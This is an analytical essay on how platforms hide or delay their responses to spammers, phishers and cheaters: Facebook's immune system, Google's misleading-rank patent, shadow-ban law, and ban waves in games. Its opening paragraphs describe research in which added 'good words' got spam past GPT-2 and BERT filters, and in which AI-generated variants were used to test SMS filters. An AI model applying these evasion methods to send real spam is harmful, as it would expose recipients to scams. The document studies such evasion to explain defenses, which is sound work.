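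Good words may still work on filters of this kind, although the evidence is thin. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, built filters from two early language models, GPT-2 and BERT. When they added good words found by analyzing a simpler filter, more spam got past the language models. An attacker could do this without sending test messages to the real target. But the filters read only the first 32 tokens of each message, roughly two dozen words, so good words near the top could have pushed the spam past that limit. Today's far larger models can read the whole message.

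Old tricks for evading filters can still backfire. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) ran 386 phishing emails through SpamAssassin, a free filter, and found that malformed formatting code raised a message's spam score, just as broken-up words had for Graham. The researchers ran the filter on their own computer, and a spammer can easily do the same. Testing against a private copy is free, doesn't damage a domain's reputation and alerts nobody. It also gives an exact score, which Google took care to hide. But a private copy lacks a large provider's current reputation data and secret features, so a message that passes it can still fail at Gmail.

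*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tests spam filters for text messages by replacing suspicious words, under a rule that forbids any change to links, email addresses or phone numbers. The rule is needed because, as Graham and Hearn explained, a scam earns nothing if the victim can't reach the scammer. An AI can produce a thousand versions of the text for very little money, but the sender still has to pay for a working link that is new to every filter.

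## Facebook's hidden responses to abusive accounts

A spammer can start working around a filter only after noticing that it has begun to block messages. Facebook tried to delay that discovery while still blocking attacks as quickly as it could. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the software, which by March 2011 was checking 25 billion user actions a day for phishing, spam and fake accounts.

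### The four phases

Stein and colleagues divide the contest into a cycle that can repeat indefinitely:

| Phase | What is happening | Who controls it | What the defender tries to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attack is running and the defender hasn't detected it | Attacker | Shorten it, with better user reports and better detection of unusual activity |
| Detect | The defender knows of the attack and is preparing a response | Attacker | Shorten it, with faster ways to build and load new rules and models |
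| Defense | The response works and the attacker hasn't noticed | Defender | Lengthen it, by hiding the response |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around | Defender | Lengthen it, by relying on features that are expensive to change |

The attacker controls the Detect phase even though the defender already knows about the attack, because the messages keep going out until a response is ready. Attackers profit during Attack and Detect. In the other two phases, they send messages that nobody reads or pay to develop new methods. The defender aims to make the whole cycle unprofitable.

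An ordinary ban protects users and alerts the attacker at the same time, but in this cycle those are separate events. Responding faster shortens the Detect phase, and making the response less visible lengthens the Defense phase. A defender can therefore, in principle, act within seconds and leave the attacker unaware for days.

An example with invented numbers shows how much each change can help. Suppose an attack runs for eight hours before the defender detects it, and the response takes another two hours to prepare. The attacker notices the response after an hour and takes 13 more hours to find a way around it. The attack works for 10 hours out of every 24, or 42% of the time. If the defender halves the Attack and Detect phases, it works for 5 hours out of 19, or 26%. If the defender instead hides the response so well that the attacker takes three days to notice, it works for 10 hours out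 of 95, or 11%. Doing both reduces this to 6%.

### Why Facebook hurried

These percentages give every hour equal weight, but attacks on a social network can grow exponentially. Stein and colleagues plot one phishing attack that began with a small set of accounts. Some people who followed the links gave away their passwords, and the attacker used their accounts to send more messages. Facebook detected the attack in its eighth hour and responded immediately. It kept improving the response as it returned accounts to their owners, and the volume of messages fell. If an attack like this doubles every hour, stopping it one hour sooner prevents about half of the messages.

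Stein and colleagues therefore prefer a rough response now to a more accurate one later. In their example, a 2% error rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. Waiting would raise the number of errors from 20 to 1,000. To make only 20 errors tomorrow, the classifier would need an error rate of 0.02%. The benefit of responding early depends on how fast the attack grows. If it grew only to 1,500 users, waiting would reduce the errors from 20 to 15, though 500 more people would have been exposed to the attack.

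The paper calls the 2% a false-positive rate, which normally means the share of innocent users that a classifier wrongly flags. Under that definition, the case for speed is weaker, because the number of innocent users a filter checks doesn't depend on the size of the attack. If the filter checks ten million innocent users, it would flag 200,000 at today's 2% rate and 100,000 at tomorrow's 1% rate.

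Facebook's software could load new rules and models without restarting. Simple counts, such as how often a link had appeared in the past hour, updated within 15 milliseconds. More complex features, such as how many different users had posted a link in a day, took up to a day to update. Facebook used the quick counts to shorten the Attack phase. It used the slower features, which attackers found harder to work around, to lengthen the Mutate phase.

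### Hiding the response

In the paper's example of a hidden response, a suspected phisher can still see the phishing messages, but no one else can, including the intended victims. *Shadow banning* originally meant this kind of hidden blocking, but many people now also use the term for quietly showing a user's posts to fewer people.

Attackers may use test accounts to check whether their messages still arrive. Stein and colleagues call these accounts "attack canaries" and recommend subverting them. One way would be to hide the messages from everyone except accounts that probably belong to the attacker. The test would then falsely reassure the attacker, much as in Google's patent on misleading search spammers. But the defender has to identify the test accounts, and a victim mistaken for one would receive the phishing link.

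Facebook also sent suspicious messages to the recipient's spam folder. One rule in the paper did this when a message contained a link and scored above 0.41 on a fake-account classifier and above 0.74 on a bad-link classifier. The sender would see no difference unless the recipients included a test account.

David Freeman, who co-wrote two later Facebook studies, has advised defenders to delay blocks and undo damage silently. For example, a site could let a group of fake accounts keep "liking" a page for several days and then quietly subtract the likes, much like the delayed bans in online games. This works when the company can reverse the harm. It can't take back a password that a victim has typed into a phishing page, so phishing calls for an immediate response, hidden if possible.

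Facebook cannot hide some of its responses. To return a stolen account to its owner, it has to lock the attacker out. *Protecting the Graph* (Stein 2011) also lists password resets, codes sent by text message, and puzzles that distinguish people from software, all of which the person using the account will notice.

A platform wants phishers to go on as before, but it usually wants ordinary users who bother others to stop, so Facebook sometimes wanted people to notice its response. Many unwanted friend requests came from real users who didn't realize they were bothering anyone, and Stein and colleagues found that explaining the problem to them substantially improved their behavior. Later research suggests that a hidden response would not have worked. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports that filtering did not change how people behaved in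 two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods. It also describes an earlier study of Facebook comments. When Facebook removed a comment and notified its author, that person became less likely to post similar ones, while filtering comments from view had no significant effect.

### Features that are expensive to change

Once attackers notice a response, how soon they return depends on how hard it is to change their methods. Facebook's early phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines, which were easy to filter. The phishers then added punctuation, formatting code and images. Facebook responded by using spam reports, signs that a message had been disguised in unusual ways, and the network addresses the messages came from. To get around the address checks, attackers needed networks of hijacked computers or proxy servers around the world. Stein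 and colleagues say this requirement destroyed that attack, but other phishers later used such networks to log in to stolen accounts.

Stein writes in the slides, "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!" Mail reputation systems such as Gmail's made links riskier for attackers to use by penalizing everything associated with a bad one. Facebook could also use its knowledge of who was connected to whom.

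*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that gives each account more than 20,000 features drawn from the accounts, groups, devices and network addresses around it. An attacker can easily control how many friend requests a fake account sends, but not how many its friends send. Surrounding a fake account with other fake ones would take many more accounts, and sending requests to real people produces rejections that other detectors can spot.

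Facebook used this system to disable hundreds of millions of accounts, which is a visible response. Before its launch, Facebook had seen attackers adapt to new detectors within hours. Xu and colleagues knew of no reports of attackers adapting to this system in more than two years of use. In a detailed one-month test, at least 97% of the accounts it flagged were abusive, with no sign that attackers were learning to avoid it. Xu and colleagues estimate that the system reduced the abusive share of accounts by 27%, from 5.2% without it to 3.8% with it.

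The result suggests that a defender can safely respond openly if the features that give attackers away are hard enough to change. But the researchers watched for adaptation for only a month, and they were assessing their own employer's system.

### Watching attackers adapt

Facebook's account-verification challenges are also visible. According to *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* (Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, 2020), even a detector with 99% precision would wrongly flag hundreds of thousands of real users a day on a platform with billions of users. Facebook therefore asked the owners of many suspected fake accounts to solve a puzzle or confirm a phone number, which let real users recover their accounts. The challenges also let attackers practice, because they learned at once whether they had passed.

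Kozlov and colleagues tested whether each new version of a challenge stopped more fakes without stopping more real people. They gave one group of suspected accounts the old version and another group the new one. After some days, a model labeled the accounts that had passed as probably real, probably fake or too inactive to tell, using signs such as the number of friends and logins. Specialists checked samples by hand. When Facebook adopted a new version, it kept a small group of accounts on the old one so that it could continue comparing the two, which researchers call a *backtest*. If a new challenge worked well at launch but later let through more fakes, attackers had probably learned to pass it.

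Facebook ran more than 120 experiments between July 2018 and May 2019, and backtests revealed three cases in which attackers had adapted to a new feature. These figures don't show how often attackers adapted, because Facebook ran backtests only on the changes it adopted and may have missed some adaptations.

Like Swire's hidden camera, the labeling model gave attackers no direct way to discover which signs it relied on, because Facebook used it only to judge experiments and never to block anyone. It still became less accurate. In July 2018, 66% of the accounts that one version labeled fake were fake, but by September only 42% were. More accounts were idle, possibly because attackers were letting them "sleep" in response to improvements in other detectors. A later version, retrained every day, was right about 71% of the accounts it labeled real in November 2018 and 61% the following May. Kozlov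 and colleagues suggest that attackers may have been trying harder to look real. A hidden detector can therefore lose accuracy when attackers change their behavior to avoid a visible one.

### How attackers find out

Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, argues that completely hiding an account's posts can't fool people for long, because all replies and views stop and anyone suspicious can log out, switch accounts or ask a friend to look. In a 2022 survey cited by *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026), 42% of people who diagnosed their own shadow ban had checked from a second account, and 44% had noticed a drop in engagement. Professional phishers can simply count the passwords they receive.

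Hiding a response delays the attacker only until they check for it. That delay may help a lot during a fast-growing attack, but much less against someone who tests every batch of messages. Giving false results to the attacker's test accounts helps if the attacker trusts those results more than the falling number of victims.

Showing a post to fewer people, or *demotion*, is harder to detect than hiding it completely. Visibility rises and falls for many reasons, so the attacker needs more tests. Leerssen notes that a platform could make detection still harder by reducing visibility gradually. But demotion protects less, since some people still see the post, so it suits misleading articles better than phishing links.

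### Users hidden by mistake

Platforms increasingly demote posts instead of removing them, according to the TikTok study, and they often do so without telling the author. Secrecy therefore affects many people who are not attackers. Someone who gets an unexplained ban can at least complain, but as Leerssen points out, a secret penalty leaves almost no opportunity to appeal. The platform also loses a way to discover its mistakes.

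X restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student, after he posted in 2023 about a proposed EU law against child abuse material, which he thought would allow mass surveillance. Universiteit Leiden (2025) reports that he learned of the restriction from other users, who told him they could no longer find him, and that X gave no explanation. According to DSA Observatory's *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, X's lawyers confirmed in January 2024 that his posts had triggered the restriction, which the company had reversed after an internal review.

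Mekić represented himself in a small-claims procedure, where he sought $1.87 in compensation for X's failure to provide its paid service. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken EU law by silently hiding his account from search suggestions (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). The court later upheld penalty payments against the company, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

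Leerssen accepts that secrecy can help against persistent spammers, but thinks platforms have reason to exaggerate how much they need it, because secrecy also protects them from bad publicity. Facebook's own results give this doubt some support, since Xu and colleagues' detector kept working even though attackers could see their accounts disappear.

### The duty to give reasons

X broke the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Article 17 (Council of the EU, 2022) requires a platform to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes or demotes their posts or suspends their accounts for breaking the law or its rules. The platform must provide the statement by the day the restriction takes effect. The statement must include the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automated tools, the rule the user broke and the ways to appeal.

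Such a statement confirms to an attacker which attempt the platform caught and when. It need not reveal a detector's exact features, because the Act requires only as much detail as is reasonably possible in the circumstances. Platforms also submit their statements to a public database, with personal data removed. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that studies of the database have found large differences in what platforms submit.

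The duty applies only if the platform has the user's contact details, and it does not cover "deceptive high-volume commercial content." The Act's preamble gives bots and fake accounts as examples of how people spread such content. The exception would probably cover a large scam run from fake accounts, but not a scam aimed at a few people, which would not be high-volume. Leerssen points out that it also excludes political influence campaigns because they are not commercial. An older EU regulation, which protects businesses that sell through platforms, instead allows secrecy toward repeat offenders. Leerssen suggests lawmakers could also consider how serious the offense is and whether the account is new, since spammers often replace banned accounts with new ones.

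Under the timing rule, a platform that waits a week before blocking an account doesn't owe the user a statement until the block takes effect. If it instead hides the account's posts immediately, it owes a statement that same day unless the exception applies. Outside that exception, a platform in the EU can no longer lawfully combine a quick response with a long Defense phase.

The European Commission can fine very large platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act. The Commission added Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox to the list of such platforms in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Peers writes that, despite Mekić's victory, case law has not yet settled whether individuals can themselves enforce the Act against platforms.

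## Google's patent on misleading search spammers

Facebook could hide its response to a phisher because phishers don't normally see their victims' screens. A search engine can't hide a page's rank, since anyone can run the search and see it. Google has patented a different way to keep spammers from learning, which is to show them a false response.

Search spammers try to get a page ranked higher than it deserves. They stuff it with keywords, add text in the same color as the background, or set up other sites that link to it. Each change is also a test. If a spammer adds fifty links and the page climbs from 40th to 20th, then adds hidden text and it stays at 20th, the spammer learns that only the links helped. *Ranking documents* (2012), US patent 8,244,722 by Ross Koningstein, points out that with ordinary ranking the spammer knows the net effect of a change as soon as the new rank appears.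 Google first applied for a patent on the method in June 2005, filed this version in January 2010, and in 2014 obtained a continuation that describes the same method.

### A rank that first moves the wrong way

In Koningstein's method, the search engine calculates a page's new rank as usual after a change, but shows other ranks during a transition period. These ranks keep moving even if nothing more happens to the page, and the movement may be delayed, reversed, random or otherwise unexpected.

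The patent gives equations for two versions. Let R be the rank the page has earned and P the rank the public sees. In the delayed version,

P″ = k₁(R − P) − k₂P′,

where P′ is the speed at which P is changing, P″ is its acceleration, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. This is the equation for a weight on a spring with a damper. The visible rank starts slowly, picks up speed and settles at R, after about 70 days in the patent's example.

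The reversed version applies the same equation to a hidden quantity y, and then sets

P = y − k₃y′.

At first, y is moving toward R but has covered little distance, so subtracting a multiple of its speed pushes the visible rank, P, the wrong way. As y slows down, the subtracted amount shrinks and P approaches R. In the patent's example, the page's rank falls for about 20 days and reaches its proper level after about 70.

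Suppose a spammer adds links in week 0 that should lift a page from 40th to 20th. With time in weeks, k₁ = 0.64, k₂ = 1.6 and k₃ = 4, the equations give these positions:

| Week | Ordinary ranking | Delayed | Reversed | Reversed, but the spammer removes the links in week 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 36 | 59 | 59 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 51 | 32 |
| 3 | 20 | 26 | 40 | 29 |
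| 4 | 20 | 23 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 37 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 39 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

(The patent works with a score, where higher is better, instead of a position. Real positions also depend on what competing pages do.)

A spammer who sees the page drop to 59th after a week will probably conclude that the links set off a penalty. If the spammer then removes them, the page jumps to 32nd and then 29th, which seems to confirm it. But the equations also temporarily reverse the effect of the removal, and the page later drifts back to 40th. After what looks like a careful test, with the links and then without them, the spammer has learned to avoid a trick that would have raised the page 20 places.

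In the delayed version, a gain of four places in the first week makes the links look weaker than they are, so the spammer may buy many more, which costs money and makes the manipulation easier to spot.

### Watching how the owner reacts

Besides confusing spammers, the search engine tests the page's owner by watching how they react to the misleading change in rank. In *Will Google Use Social Engineering to Fight Search Engine Spam?* (2012), Bill Slawski, who wrote about search patents, gives the example of someone who stuffs a page with keywords, then removes them after the page drops. That reaction suggests that the person added the keywords only to raise the page's rank.

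Detection is central to what Google patented. The independent claims of *Ranking documents*, which define the legally protected method, all include comparing the transition ranks with changes to the page or its links, then adjusting or lowering the page's rank if the comparison suggests manipulation. If the signs are suspicious but not conclusive, the search engine can make larger changes to the page's rank or add random noise to provoke a clearer reaction. Once the evidence is conclusive, it can treat the page, the whole site or the links to it as spam.

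A false change in rank is better evidence than a natural one because the search engine controls its timing. An owner who already planned to remove some links this week would do so whether the page had falsely risen or fallen. If removals are much more common after false falls, the falls are probably causing them.

A reaction is stronger evidence of spam when fewer honest owners react the same way. Suppose one in ten of the pages under test belongs to a spammer, and that after a false fall 60% of spammers undo their last change, compared with 10% of honest owners. A page whose owner undoes the change then has a 40% chance of being spam. If the owner does it again in a second test, the chance rises to 80%, assuming the two reactions are independent. But if 40% of honest owners also undo their changes, two reactions raise the chance to only 20%.

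Many honest owners do watch their rank closely, and search engine optimization (SEO) professionals adjust pages and track the results for a living. In Search Engine Journal's *What Is Rank Transition & What Does It Mean for SEO?*, the SEO consultant Jenn Mathews describes a familiar sequence in which a client's rankings fall after legitimate work, the consultant makes more changes, and the rankings fall further. The method could easily misclassify this as spamming. A rival could also, in principle, forge the evidence by pointing spam links at a competitor's page and removing them when its rank fell.

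### Waiting for the true rank

Both of the patent's equations end at the rank the page has earned, so a spammer can defeat them by waiting. In the example, anyone who ignores the first nine weeks and looks in the tenth gets the right answer. Mathews similarly advises her clients to wait a few months before judging a change. A spammer who waits also gives the search engine no reaction to observe.

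A spammer who waits ten weeks for each result can run only about five tests a year one after another. But a spammer with many sites can run tests at the same time, as the marketplace scammer did with three accounts. For example, the spammer could add links to twenty sites, leave twenty similar ones alone, and compare the two groups after ten weeks.

Averaging over many pages before then is less reliable, because the patent allows the search engine to apply the same transition to every page on a site or server, or to pages that share an author or design. Those pages would all fall in rank together, so their average would be as misleading as any one of them. For a more reliable average, the spammer would need sites that appear unrelated, which takes more money and effort.

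The search engine also can't use the reversed version every time. A spammer who knew that good changes always caused a fall would take each fall as a sign that the change had worked. So the patent allows the search engine to pick the transition at random and to vary the time before a result appears.

Some spammers don't have time to wait to learn how a change really affects a page's rank. For example, someone selling Christmas goods in November gains nothing by finding out in January. The patent predicts that spammers will react to an unexpected fall in rank, "particularly if their client is upset with the results."

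Delaying a page's rise in the rankings makes the spammer wait for the extra visitors as well as for the information, whereas delaying a ban lets the attacker keep profiting until the ban takes effect. Searchers lose from a delayed rise mainly when the page has really improved.

### Honest pages and worse results

The search engine often can't determine in advance whether an improvement is genuine. If an honest owner's better article had earned 20th place, the reversed version would show it at 59th after a week. The last column of the table has the opposite error in week 3, when it puts a page at 29th that has earned only 40th. Errors this far down matter little because most people look at only the first few results, but the same equations could briefly push a useful page off the first screen. The search engine could limit the damage by misleading only owners already suspected of spamming,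 but it would then catch fewer of the other spammers.

A related Google patent describes a narrower use of noise, intended to spare honest users. The system in Grundman (2013), *Reverse engineering circumvention of spam detection algorithms*, gives each business listing a spam score, adds random noise to it, and leaves out listings whose noisy score is above a threshold. According to *google attacks reverse engineering*, the noise should be large enough to interfere with spammers' tests but small enough not to affect the ranking of legitimate listings.

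If the threshold is 70 and the noise adds or subtracts up to 5, a listing with a score of 20 always gets in, while one with a score of 68 gets in only some of the time. This interferes with a search like Lowd and Meek's, which depends on finding messages close to a filter's threshold, and has little effect on anyone else. But if each submission received fresh noise, a spammer could submit similar listings repeatedly and average out the noise.

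### Whether Google has used it

Google has never confirmed using the rank-transition method. In a 2013 video, *What's the latest SEO misconception*, Matt Cutts, who then led Google's work against search spam, discussed what appears to be this patent. He described a patent on observing how people change their pages after an update, and said that some publishers had reacted by asking "Why bother at all". He answered that a patent doesn't mean Google is currently using the technology. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Cutts Say Search Flux Not Meant To Trick SEOs?* (2013) quotes a forum member who noticed that Cutts had not flatly denied using it. Search Engine Journal reports that other Google employees, including John Mueller, have since made Cutts's general point about patents.

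Cutts did say later in 2013 that Google had many algorithms "specifically designed to frustrate spammers." Schwartz's *Google's Matt Cutts On Search Spammers* reports that one tactic was to hint to people, a week or two in advance, that their site would drop. Cutts said some spammers gave up as a result. This is evidence that Google used timing to wear spammers down, but not that it showed false ranks, because the hint was true.

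Site owners' observations can't settle whether Google uses the patented method. On the forum WebmasterWorld (2013), an owner reported that a page once ranked first for a phrase now appeared around 150th one day, 650th another and 450th another. Every SEO consultant the owner had asked blamed the patented method. But an earlier Google update had already hit the site, and ordinary recalculations also make ranks fluctuate. Mathews, who believes Google uses the method, tracked a redesigned site whose average position stabilized after about 90 days. But the redesign had added more than 500 pages, which a search engine could take months to assess without any deception.

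These reports suggest that publishing the patent had an effect even if Google never falsified a rank. A spammer who suspects that any change in rank might be false has less reason to trust a test. Honest site owners have the same doubt, and some stopped trying to understand their results.

### What spam-update notices disclose

Google now announces some changes to its spam detection as "spam updates," in notices that are short and, as far as anyone can tell, true. In *August 2026 spam update* (2026), Google posted the start and end times, 18 and 21 August, and said the update applied to all languages worldwide. According to PPC Land's *Google's third spam update of 2026 hits every language and region* (2026), Google published no list of targets, blog post or new spam policies with it. Spammers therefore learn when Google changed its detection, but almost nothing about what it changed.

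The next update also made the timing harder to interpret. It ran from 24 September to 8 October, while the previous few had taken about two days each. Schwartz (2026), in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out*, recorded three separate periods of large ranking changes and couldn't rule out that Google had made other updates during that time. The owner of a page that dropped in the rankings on 5 October would have had trouble working out why. Google called it a normal spam update and didn't explain why it took so long.

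Recovery is slow too. Google tells site owners that changes may help if its automated systems learn "over a period of months" that a site complies with its policies. If an update has cancelled the benefit of spam links, the site can't regain it. A site owner who fixes five things at once may see an improvement months later without knowing which fix mattered. The delay slows learning much as the patent's transition would, but without showing anyone a false rank.

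Google defended this secrecy in court in January 2026, while resisting an order to give competitors data that included a spam score for each page in its index. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes an affidavit in which Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that "fighting spam depends on obscurity." If the scores leaked, she argued, spammers could use them to find legitimate websites that Google considered low-risk, then buy or hack them. Google also had a commercial reason to keep the data from its competitors.

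The UK's Competition and Markets Authority now wants more disclosure. Its *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to rank ordinary results by objective criteria and to give at least 30 business days' notice of material changes if publishers could act to avoid or reduce the effect on their rank. For other changes that may shift rankings significantly, the minimum is 15 business days, provided that Google can explain what is changing and why. Google has until 17 December 2026 to comply. Search Engine Journal notes that the rule doesn't require Google to publish its algorithm. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Documents Advance Notice For Significant Ranking Updates* that Google published guidance in late November on when sites will get advance notice.

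Before the CMA imposed the rule, Google warned that some third-party proposals would make spam harder to fight. If the notice period covered a spam update, spammers would have six weeks to prepare for it. Deliberately false ranks would also be hard to reconcile with objective criteria, because the patent's transition moves a page when the page itself has not changed.

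## Delayed bans in online games

Companies that run online games openly delay banning cheaters, much as the search engine described in Google's patent waits weeks before showing a page's true rank. Their software may detect a cheat as soon as the player joins a game, but they often wait days or weeks before banning the account, sometimes along with thousands of others in a ban wave.

### How sellers keep a cheat working

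The most common cheats in shooting games are aimbots, which aim the player's weapon automatically, and wallhacks, which show opponents through walls. In *Anti-Cheat*, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied 80 websites that sell these cheats by subscription for $10 to $240 a month. They estimate that 30,000 to 174,000 people buy a cheat from these sites each month. Most of the sites have a status page where customers can see whether each cheat is working and whether anti-cheat software detects it.

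Customers subscribe because a cheat needs constant repair. It has to find values such as a player's health in the game's memory, and *Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025) explains that these values move whenever the developer rebuilds the game. Even an update unrelated to cheating can therefore break a cheat. Anti-cheat software makes more work for the seller by checking whether anyone has altered the game's files, scanning other programs on the computer, and looking for *signatures*, patterns in the code of known cheats. A company usually needs a copy of a cheat to write a signature for it. Valve, which makes the shooter Counter-Strike and runs the game store Steam, asks players to email it any new cheats they find, especially private ones that aren't on a public website.

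Collins and colleagues followed the status pages of nine sites for 37 days. After one small update to the shooter The Finals, half of the cheats they were monitoring for it went down within a day. A later patch took five cheats offline, and the sellers had them back in two to seven days. On average, cheats for VALORANT, which had the strongest anti-cheat software of the 11 games tested, worked 50% of the time. Those for Counter-Strike 2, which had some of the weakest, worked 86% of the time. (These figures rely on what the sellers told their customers.)

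Before selling a repaired cheat, the seller wants to know whether it will get users banned. Immediate bans let the seller find out quickly. *Vanguard x VALORANT*, by Chavez, a data engineer at VALORANT's maker, Riot Games, describes the routine as changing the cheat, getting a new account, seeing whether it gets banned, and repeating. Chavez writes that Riot often detects a cheater immediately but delays the ban to slow this testing.

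### Valve's move to delayed bans

Valve released its anti-cheat system, VAC, in 2002. According to the gaming site Blix.gg, the first version banned cheaters almost as soon as it detected them. *Valve Anti-Cheat*, a page on the Valve-hosted Valve Developer Community wiki, says that these bans at first lasted only 24 hours and that Valve later raised them to one year and then five. While bans lasted 24 hours, a seller could use the same test account again the next day.

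The second version, VAC2, arrived in 2005. Valve's *Client Update* (2005) reported in June that VAC2 was running only on test servers, and in August Valve's *Product Update* (2005) made it the default for servers on the Half-Life engine. VAC2 made bans permanent and delayed them. It flags an account immediately but gives the player no sign until the ban.

The wiki says Valve delayed bans to catch as many cheaters as possible, though neither of Valve's two notices explains the delay. It also says Valve keeps its list of detected programs secret because publishing it would only help cheat developers. The wiki puts the usual delay at a few days to a week, while Blix.gg says three to four weeks. Since the delay varies, both could be right about different periods.

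### What a ban wave hides

A cheat seller can learn from an immediate ban which version of the cheat the company detected, roughly what the player was doing at the time, and that the check was already running that day. After a wave of delayed bans, a seller with thousands of banned customers can't easily tell any of this. The customers may have used several versions over several weeks, and the company may have added the check at any point before or during that time.

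A seller can recover some of the information by giving each version its own marked account, as the marketplace scammer did with disguised features. Suppose the seller releases a version every week, and a wave in week six bans the accounts for versions 1 to 4 but spares those for 5 and 6. The seller can then look at what changed in version 5. But the company may have flagged the accounts for versions 5 and 6 too, and may be saving those bans for a later wave.

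A surviving account is therefore only weak evidence that the cheat is undetected. Suppose the seller thinks version 5 has an even chance of being undetected, and that each wave bans a random 60% of the flagged accounts. If the account survives one wave, that chance rises to 71%, and after a second wave to 86%. If waves are monthly, customers could have been using a detected cheat for two months by then.

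In *Playing Dirty Without Cheating*, Collins, Muench and Chothia (2025) report that when they tried to get banned on purpose, ban waves and shadow bans made it hard to know whether a game had banned them. Because they had tried many things, they also had trouble working out what had triggered a ban. In Apex Legends, they used software that produced keystrokes and clicks for them. They could still play the next day, so they sped up the software, and then the game banned them. They could narrow the cause down to either inputs from outside software or timing too regular for a human, but no further.

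Even a delayed ban wave reveals that the company has found the cheat. After Activision banned 20,000 Call of Duty: Warzone accounts in one wave, an administrator of the cheat site EngineOwning said its developers would continue to "work on the detection," according to PC Gamer's *20,000 Call of Duty*. A wave also shows that the anti-cheat software has changed. Blizzard, which makes Overwatch, says its large waves follow new detection criteria and are usually the only obvious sign of an anti-cheat update.

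### A secret check that lasted 13 days

Companies rarely disclose how long a secret check works before sellers get around it. Valve did so once, in February 2014, after Reddit users accused VAC of collecting the names of websites they visited. Gabe Newell, the head of Valve, replied in a post that the company doesn't usually discuss VAC because doing so gives cheaters more opportunities to attack it, as bit-tech's *Valve denies transmitting users' DNS cache* reports.

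Many people used paid cheats without paying, so sellers made the cheats contact a server to confirm the purchase. When VAC found such a cheat, it searched the computer's DNS cache, a record of recently looked-up internet names, for the names of these servers. If it found a match, it sent a scrambled form of the entry to Valve, which checked it again and marked the player for a future ban. According to Newell's figures, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Valve Says Its Anti-cheat System Doesn't Spy on Users*, fewer than one in a thousand computers triggered the search, and it led to 570 bans.

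Valve's check of the DNS cache stopped working after 13 days because cheat sellers had learned to manipulate the cache. They could keep their payment servers as long as they hid the traces of contacting them. Valve then withdrew the check, according to *Gabe Newell gives some rare insight into Valve Anti-Cheat system* (Rose, 2014).

The check caught about 44 cheaters a day. Delaying the bans didn't let any of them escape, because an account stays flagged even after the check stops working. But waiting longer than 13 days would have caught no one else, so in Axelrod and Iliev's terms the check had low persistence and was worth using early.

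The reports don't explain how sellers discovered the check. Sellers may not have needed any bans to find it, because VAC runs on players' computers, where they can study its code even if delayed bans hide its results. The thirteen-day figure also comes from only one check, which Newell discussed because users had already noticed it. Checks that nobody notices may last much longer.

### VALORANT's holiday code freeze

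Riot releases no code during its winter holiday, so its anti-cheat software, Vanguard, gets no new detections. Koskinas's *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record* charts the share of ranked VALORANT games that included a cheater over the break that ended in January 2025. The share rose during the break, briefly reaching 10% in Brazil, and fell below 1% worldwide after updates resumed. Over the weekend of 10 to 13 January, Riot banned almost seven accounts a minute, its highest sustained rate on record.

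Koskinas, who works on Vanguard, says the spikes coincide "almost exactly" with the freeze and blames the lack of new detections. But other things changed during those weeks. Many employees were away, as WIN.gg notes, so fewer people could review suspicious accounts. Many players were presumably on holiday too, with more time to try cheats. The freeze alone also can't explain why Brazil fared so much worse than other regions, which Koskinas attributes to the local popularity of pixelbots, simple programs that look for an enemy's outline on the screen and move the mouse toward it.

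Riot can also count only the games in which it knows somebody cheated. If it never detected some of the holiday's cheats, the true peak was higher than the chart shows.

Riot plans to prepare "surprise" updates for future breaks, which would help test what caused the earlier rise in cheating. Staff would still be away and players would still have time off, so if cheating stays low, the update freeze was probably the main cause.

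Even if the freeze caused the whole increase, the chart isn't evidence for faster bans. Vanguard's existing checks kept running during the break, but no new ones were added. A company can add checks every day and still delay banning the players they catch.

### What the wait costs honest players

Chavez admits that some players have to suffer so that Riot can delay its bans. To see how much, suppose that 100 people a day start using a cheat the company can already detect. If it bans them immediately, the seller repairs the cheat after two days and 200 bans. If it waits 14 days and then bans everyone at once, it catches 1,400 people, who have cheated for an average of seven days each, or 9,800 days in total. The delay therefore produces 1,200 more bans and allows about eight days of cheating for each extra ban.

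But this calculation flatters the delay. If the company bans immediately, the 1,200 people it misses will be using the repaired version, and it will catch them when it learns to detect that one. Over several rounds, waiting makes each wave larger but also makes waves less frequent. A better measure is how many people are cheating on an average day, which depends on how long cheaters can play between one round of bans and the next:

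| Policy | Days to detect the repaired version | Days of waiting | People cheating on an average day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate bans | 30 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Delayed bans, seller learns just as much | 30 | 14 | 2,100 |
| Delayed bans, seller learns less | 10 | 14 | 1,100 |

(The repair again takes two days after the first bans, during which the company bans new users of the old version immediately. Anyone who comes back on a new account counts as a new cheater.)

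In this model, a 14-day delay helps only if it lets the company detect the next version more than 14 days sooner. That could happen if the seller doesn't know which check caught the cheat and so leaves in the part that gave it away. Valve's reason for waiting, to catch more people in each wave, is therefore weaker than Riot's, which is to keep the seller from learning what was detected.

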